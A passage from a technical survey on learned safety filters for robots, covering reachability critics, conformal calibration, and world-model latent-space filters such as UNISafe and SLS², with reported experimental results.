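Every update now shrinks the error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the estimates converge to a single solution. In the example, that solution is $V(A) = 1$ and $V(B) = 0.5 - 1.5\gamma$, which is −0.85 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The method matched analytic and numerical solutions on small problems and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

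Discounting makes states look safer than they are. If the robot spends $n$ steps at a margin of 0.5 before an unavoidable crash, the discounted value is $0.5 - 1.5\gamma^n$. This value is positive when the crash is at least 11 steps away for $\gamma = 0.9$, and at least 110 steps away for $\gamma = 0.99$. Engineers therefore raise $\gamma$ toward 1 during training.

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the discount as ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation, which also has a single solution but does not move the boundary $V = 0$.

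### How often critics miss a coming failure

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often critics classify a state as safe when the robot is going to fail. The researchers trained critics for a fixed walking policy on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, then applied them to recordings from a real one. They pushed the robot or threw balls at it, and counted any loss of balance as a failure. In the ball test, a hit also counted.

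Chen and colleagues compared three ways to train the critic. The one-step critic uses the discounted equation. Their multi-step critic takes the smallest margin over a random number of recorded steps, and sometimes includes the critic's current estimate for the state at the end of those steps. The third critic learns directly from the smallest margin in the rest of each run. They treat it as a best case because robots in normal operation rarely produce complete, separate runs. The table gives the share of states before or during a failure that each critic classified as safe.

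| | One-step | Multi-step | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.31% | 0.21% | 0.09% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.68% | 6.49% | 2.71% |
| Simulation, balls | 60.47% | 6.12% | 2.05% |
| Real robot, pushes | 45.21% | 20.31% | 19.92% |
| Real robot, balls | 72.20% | 30.54% | 23.21% |

Discounting is probably not the main reason for the one-step critic's poor results, since a nearly undiscounted one-step version still missed 47% on flat ground. Each one-step update passes information about a fall back by only one time step, so the critic may not have had time to converge in 2,000 gradient steps.

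The drop in accuracy from simulation to the real robot matters more for safety. Even the critic trained on complete runs missed about 20% of these states on the real robot, compared with 0.09% in simulation. Better training targets can't fix this, because the critic learned the simulator's dynamics. A critic needs no explicit model during operation, but model error still enters through its training data.

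### Failure under this policy or under any policy

The critics in the humanoid tests predict what will happen if the robot keeps following one particular policy, whereas the reachability value describes what the best possible policy could achieve. The same state can therefore be safe by one measure and unsafe by the other.

Suppose a task policy in state A moves to B with 10% probability at every step. It will eventually crash, so its failure probability is 100%. But $V(A) = 1$, because another policy could stay in A forever. A filter that uses the task policy's failure probability would replace the policy in A, although blocking the move to B would be enough.

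*Recovery RL*, by Brijen Thananjeyan, Ashwin Balakrishna and colleagues, uses a critic of the first kind, which estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. A separate recovery policy takes over when this estimate exceeds a threshold. The estimate for A in the example is 43% with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 90% with $\gamma = 0.99$, so the meaning of a threshold depends on the discount factor. The critic also becomes outdated as the policy changes, and it learns from violations that must be collected beforehand.

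In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) update the critic and the policy together. The critic evaluates the current policy, and its value limits how much credit the policy gets for future reward. They report almost no violations at test time in simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances. Their convergence proof covers finite sets of states and inputs, but the tests used neural networks.

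Rao and colleagues note that the states one policy can keep safe always lie within the largest safe set. An accurate critic for a fixed policy is therefore conservative. However, their equation averages over any randomness that the adversary doesn't control. If an action leads to a value of 0.2 with 90% probability and to −1 otherwise, the average is 0.08, and the action counts as safe although it fails one time in ten.

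Another weakness of a critic for the best possible policy is that it can correctly predict that some policy could avoid failure when the filter's backup policy would not. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the learned policy as untrusted and use a supervisor to check it. Oh and colleagues tested a shield-like filter that works similarly, and it allowed fewer violations than their filter based on a critic alone.

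In *ISAACS*, Kai-Chieh Hsu, Duy Nguyen and Jaime Fisac make the backup policy robust by training it against an opponent, a second network that learns disturbances that reduce the safety margin. The policy learns to keep that margin large. This extends the worst-case game to systems too large to solve on a grid. But the critic's values are too high if the opponent misses the worst disturbance. The designer also still has to choose how strong the opponent may be.

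### Learning the allowed inputs directly

A filter ultimately only needs to know which inputs are safe in the current state. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety filters for black-box dynamical systems by learning discriminating hyperplanes*, have a network learn this directly. For each state, it outputs a vector $a(x)$ and a number $b(x)$, and the filter allows only inputs with

$$a(x)^\top u \ge b(x).$$

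The boundary of this condition is the *discriminating hyperplane*. A barrier-function filter uses an inequality of the same form but derives it from $h$ and the dynamics. For the car at 13 m and 10 m/s, with brakes that may provide only 4 m/s², the condition would require at least 49.5% of full braking force.

Lavanakul and colleagues describe two ways to train the network. One uses labels from a safe set that engineers have already verified, and the other uses reinforcement learning without labels. Either way, the filter doesn't depend on the task, so engineers can reuse it for other tasks. But a single hyperplane can't represent every set of safe inputs. If an obstacle is straight ahead and the car could avoid it by steering left or right, the safe inputs lie on both sides of the unsafe ones, and the network has to exclude the safe inputs on one side.

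### Errors near the boundary

A filter uses the critic only to decide whether a state's value is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is zero, overestimating the value by 0.1 has no effect when the true value is 3, but when it is −0.05, the state looks safe even though failure is already unavoidable. States near the threshold may be a small part of the data, but a task policy that gains reward there visits them often.

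Average error can therefore be misleading. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues on the ball task, a critic with a mean squared error of 0.11 missed 18% of the failures, while one with an error of 0.13 missed only 6%.

One remedy is to prove that the critic is correct. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) gives conditions on a learned critic that a verifier can check. If a proof isn't feasible, an engineer can calibrate the filter's threshold, for example with conformal prediction. The engineer runs the system until it has failed 199 times, takes from each failed run one state at which failure was already unavoidable, and sorts the critic's values for these states. If the filter intervenes whenever the critic's value is at or below the 190th smallest, it will catch at least 95% of such states in similar runs.

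Calibration corrects a critic that is too optimistic by a similar amount everywhere, but it can't help much if the critic ranks states wrongly. If the critic gives 0.3 both to states from which the robot will fall and to most states in ordinary walking, any threshold that catches the falls also stops the robot from walking. The calibration runs must also come from the real system, which would mean 199 real falls for the humanoid, because a threshold set in simulation wouldn't account for the increase from 0.09% to 20% on that robot.

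## Safety filters in the latent space of a world model

Most of the filters above need a known state, such as a distance and a speed, and a formula for failure. A robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets receives camera images instead of a known state, and nobody can write down an equation for when the sweets will spill, though anyone watching a recording can mark when they do. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for such failures. It computes a reachability value on a world model's *latent state*, a list of numbers into which a neural network compresses the images.

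### From labelled images to a safety value

1. Record images $o_t$ and actions $a_t$ from the robot, including some failures, and label each moment as failed or not.
2. Train a world model on the recordings. Its encoder turns images into a latent state $z_t$, and its dynamics network $f$ predicts the next latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and $a_t$.
3. Train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on the labels, with negative outputs for failures and positive outputs otherwise. The classifier replaces the safety margin.
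4. Learn a value $V(z)$ and a safety policy by reinforcement learning, using the discounted safety Bellman equation. The trials take place in *imagination*, which means that $f$ predicts every next state and the real robot doesn't move.
5. During operation, predict the latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ that the task policy's action would lead to. If $V(\hat z_{t+1})$ exceeds a small threshold, apply the action. Otherwise, apply the safety policy's action.

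During training, only the first step can cause real spills, since the safety policy can fail thousands of times in imagination at no cost.

In a hardware test, the filter had to keep a robot arm from spilling Skittles as it picked up an open bag. Nakamura and colleagues report that one or two Skittles occasionally fell out. They attribute many of these failures to the cameras, which cannot show where the Skittles lie inside the bag. A worse failure occurred when the bag's open end was out of view of both the wrist and front cameras.

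In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested the same type of filter in simulation. An arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Over 1,000 random starting conditions, the task policy failed in 41% of runs without the filter and 30% with it. The filter overrode only 7% of the actions, which suggests that it missed many dangerous ones.

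### Imagined futures outside the training data

A world model makes a prediction for every action, including actions unlike any in its data. Seo and colleagues show the consequences with a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the car drives into that region, the model predicts that it will jump out to a safe place. A value learned from this prediction is far too high.

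Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats high epistemic uncertainty as a failure. Each of $K$ networks predicts a Gaussian distribution $p_k$ over the next latent state, and the uncertainty is

$$u = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_k H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\log\int p(z)^2\,\mathrm dz .$$

$H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term covers all uncertainty, and the second removes the noise that the individual networks predict. If two networks predict means that are 0.2 apart, $u$ is 0.12 when each predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.67 when the standard deviation is 0.05.

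UNISafe then replaces the classifier's margin with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. This margin is negative after a failure and also after any transition with an uncertainty above $\epsilon$. The reachability value then keeps the robot out of states in which it could no longer avoid an uncertain transition.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on held-out recordings, with one score per trajectory. This limits false alarms, since most transitions in most new trajectories of the same kind will fall below $\epsilon$. Dangerous transitions can also fall below $\epsilon$, and the calibration doesn't limit how many do, because nobody has examples of unseen failures to calibrate on.

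In a test where the car never entered the unsafe region in the training data, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold $\epsilon$ by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. A detector that only checked for unusual latent states recognised 56%, probably because the model tends to map strange situations to ordinary-looking latent states.

In the block task, UNISafe reduced failures from 30% to 20%, but it overrode 38% of the actions and increased unfinished runs from 1% to 8%. A version that used the variance between the networks' mean predictions had slightly fewer failures (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished.

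Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that played Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower. The training data consisted of 720 recordings, 90 of which showed failures. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

### Errors on which the whole ensemble agrees

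Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, construct a case in which the ensemble's predictions agree but are wrong. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. All the networks had learned the normal speed, so their predictions still agreed inside the zone, and the uncertainty stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

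ACoFi, a filter by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, failed in the same test. It adjusts its threshold when the learned value differs from its training target. The same wrong model produced both the value and the target, so the difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. The error is $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$, where the encoder computes $z_t$ from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius $q$, and the filter uses the lowest value within that radius:

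$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q} V(z).$$

Suppose $V(\hat z_{t+1})$ is 0.4 and falls by 0.2 per unit of latent distance in the worst direction. Within a radius of $q = 0.5$, the lowest value is 0.3, so a filter with a threshold of 0.15 passes the action. With $q = 2$, the lowest value is zero and the filter intervenes. The radius has an upper limit calibrated on earlier trajectories, and the filter uses this limit until it has collected some errors.

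Their theorem bounds the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius. With the settings from their simulated arm experiment, the bound for an episode of $T$ steps is $0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T$, which holds with 95% probability. For 100 steps, the bound is 0.47, so the error may exceed the radius at almost half of them. The value can be wrong even when the error is within the radius, because the minimum accounts for a wrong position after one step, but $V$ is still based on the original dynamics from there on. In the slippery zone, the car would keep moving faster than those dynamics predict.

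Cao and Bansal tested four filters (their own, UNISafe, ACoFi and the original filter) on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful action sequences with each filter under three conditions, for 480 runs in total. When they jerked the tomato out of the pan, their filter and UNISafe both rescued many of the failed throws, while ACoFi and the original filter mostly did not. When they delayed the images by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many as the next best. Their filter took about 40 ms per step, twice as long as the others but within the 67 ms available.

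The replays didn't react to interventions, which may have favoured UNISafe. In a simulation where the task policy did react, UNISafe had the fewest failures after the world model's timing changed. But it often classified the robot's situation as unfamiliar, and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter completed more runs but, like Fisac and colleagues' online check, it can respond only after an error has appeared.

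### Smoother corrections and new constraints

All these filters switch abruptly from the task policy to the safety policy. A barrier condition would allow smaller corrections, but a value function learned from a classifier is often unsuitable for such a condition. For example, if the classifier outputs 1 for every image without a spill and −1 for every image with one, and there is little discounting, $V$ is close to 1 wherever the robot can still avoid a spill and close to −1 everywhere else.

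A barrier filter limits how fast $V$ may fall. Here $V$ stays constant until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set. Its gradient is therefore zero inside the set, so the linear inequality places no limit on the input, and the filter has to stop the robot in a single step at the edge. The car's value doesn't have this problem, because it is a distance and shrinks gradually as the car approaches the wall.

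A latent barrier filter therefore needs a classifier whose output changes gradually as failure approaches. One way to achieve this is to penalise steep gradients during training. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, by Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), presents a method for learning a barrier function in latent space that corrects actions smoothly. Cao and Bansal use this method to train the margin for all the filters they compare.

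Another limitation is that the classifier determines what counts as failure before $V$ is learned. If the operator later forbids the arm from touching a particular shelf, engineers have to retrain both the classifier and $V$. *AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), makes the constraint a parameter of the latent-space filter, so the operator can change it during operation.

### Encoders that discard the hazard

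A filter on the latent state can use only the information the encoder keeps. The encoder is trained to produce predictable latent states, and it may drop information about an obstacle if that information does little to make them predictable. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures the effect of losing such information. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, the filter must make the same decision about an action in both, so it either accepts the action where it is dangerous or refuses it where it is safe.

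Two recorded latent states are almost never identical, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If one cell holds 60 safe and 5 unsafe transitions, and another holds 140 safe ones, the overlap is 60/200, or 30%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the whole first cell to stop the 5 unsafe transitions, so it refuses at least 30% of the safe ones. A trained classifier can still separate transitions within a cell if their latent states differ.

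In their test, a planner steered a simulated ball through a maze with a block in a random position. The cameras showed the block, but the ball's own position and speed measurements did not. Mootz and colleagues compared three places where the safety labels can enter the training:

- a classifier on top of an unchanged world model
- the training of the world model itself
- a separate encoder that learns only from the labels and runs beside the world model

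They calibrated each filter to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions. As another check, they rendered 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other.

| | Classifier only | Labels in world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
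| Unsafe actions accepted, danger from block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached with filter | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced these shares to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed fewer wall contacts, mainly because they stopped the ball so often.

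The difference between 1.8% and 15.3% in the first column shows a weakness in the conformal guarantee. The guarantee covers unsafe actions as a whole, and most of them in this test involved walls, which the classifier could recognise. It therefore held even though the filter could not detect the block at all. If blocks became more common after calibration, the overall miss rate would rise toward 15%.

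The evidence comes from one maze and one world model. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated on random actions, so the 2% does not apply to the actions that the planner proposes. A separate encoder can recover what the first encoder drops, but not what the cameras never recorded, such as sweets hidden inside a bag.

### Conformal tubes in latent space

The filters above estimate safety with a learned value. *Pixels to Proofs* instead applies robust predictive control to the latent state, using a method called SLS². The latent state combines the encoded image with the change since the previous image, which gives 24 numbers for a task in which two arms move a rope. The researchers trained the dynamics network to predict five steps ahead, because errors at each step carry into the next. When they trained it on single steps instead, the success rate for moving a simulated two-joint arm to its goal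 dropped from 84% to 25%.

The planner then needs a bound on the prediction error:

1. On calibration transitions, compute the errors $e_i = s_i^+ - f(s_i,u_i)$ between the encoded and the predicted next latent state.
2. Fit a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the typical shape of the errors, and give each error the score $r_i = e_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}e_i$.
3. For a plan of $T$ steps with a permitted failure probability $\delta$, choose the conformal bound $q$ on the score for a miss rate of $\delta/T$ per step.
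4. Use the ellipsoid $\{e : e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e \le q\}$ as the set of possible errors at each step.

System-level synthesis, which A-SLS also uses, turns these ellipsoids into a tube around the planned latent trajectory and optimises the feedback together with the plan. A classifier $c(z)$ scores states to detect constraint violations. Conformal calibration on images of violations gives a threshold $\eta$ that a new violation exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. The planner requires a score of at least $\eta + \tau_k$ at step $k$, where $\tau_k$ is a linear approximation of the most the score can fall within the tube.

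The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the latent states and inputs stay inside the tube for all $T$ steps. It relies on three conditions:

- At each step, the score of the new error is exchangeable with the calibration scores.
- The error set at the latent state that the robot actually reaches fits inside the one used in the plan. This is automatic with a fixed $\Sigma$, which the researchers used in two of three tasks.
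- Deviations from the plan follow the linearised latent dynamics. The tube has no margin for linearisation error, which Fang and colleagues bound explicitly.

The theorem doesn't cover the classifier's errors, so a claim about constraint violations has to include the probability of those errors. The theorem also applies only to a single plan, although the controller replans at every step.

The calibration transitions came from the same kind of demonstrations as the training data, so the guarantee applies to plans that produce errors like those in the demonstrations. It is doubtful that plans do so in the task where an arm moves a cube and has to keep its gripper below 9 cm. Without this limit, the planner tends to lift the cube higher because of what the model learned from the demonstrations. The limit therefore pushes the robot toward motions that may be rare in the calibration data. Keeping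 the tube inside an ellipsoid around the data doesn't rule out such motions.

The permitted failure probability was 10% for the two-joint arm and the cube, and 40% for the rope. The theorem guarantees only 60% coverage for the rope if the 40% applies to the whole plan, and guarantees nothing over a ten-step plan if it applies to each step.

The simulation results are much better than these guarantees. The table shows, for each task and method, the share of about 35 runs that had no constraint violation. The third row is the researchers' own implementation of a latent reachability filter.

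| | Two-joint arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same constraints, no tube | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Latent reachability filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No safety constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |

Comparing the first two rows shows how much the tube contributes. In the rope task, the reachability filter led to more violations than no filter at all, because its value function did not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. SLS² had no violations in 35 runs, which rules out a violation rate above about 8% at 95% confidence. The method took 0.36 s per step for the cube and 0.65 s for the rope, while the recordings for both tasks had a step every 0.05 s. The researchers tested only the planner without constraints or tubes on real arms.

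### From latent safety to real safety

The tube in SLS² contains latent states, but a collision occurs between the actual rope and an obstacle. A latent certificate therefore applies to the real system only if the encoder keeps the relevant information and the failure labels are correct.

Theorists have begun to express the first condition as a margin. According to Mootz and colleagues, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a latent barrier function keeps the real system safe if it leaves a margin proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. A 2026 paper by Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian adds a margin for the encoder. Let $h(x)$ be the safety of a real state $x$, and choose one reference state $x_z$ for each latent state $z$. The *fiber defect* is

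$$D(z) = \sup_x\,[h(x_z) - h(x)],$$

where $x$ ranges over all reachable real states that the encoder maps to $z$. Suppose the ball is 0.5 m from the block in the reference state and 0.1 m from it in another state with the same latent state. The defect is then 0.4 m, and a certificate for the reference state guarantees a distance of only 0.1 m. If the ball could also be touching the block, the certificate would guarantee nothing.

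Computing the defect requires the real states, which engineers usually don't have when they use a latent filter. Monitoring prediction errors doesn't solve the problem either, because if the encoder drops the block from every image, the predicted and observed latent states can match perfectly until the ball hits the block.

Labels can be wrong even in simulation. In the rope task, the researchers estimated the rope's lowest point by subtracting a typical sag from the height of its ends. If the rope sags 3 cm more than that, some images labelled as safe show collisions. The classifier learns these mistakes, and conformal calibration doesn't reveal them, because the held-out labels contain them too. Mootz and colleagues trained all their encoders on labels that did not count contacts during the action, and corrected this only for the evaluation. Finding such errors requires a measurement that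 doesn't depend on the labels, such as weighing the bag of sweets after each run.
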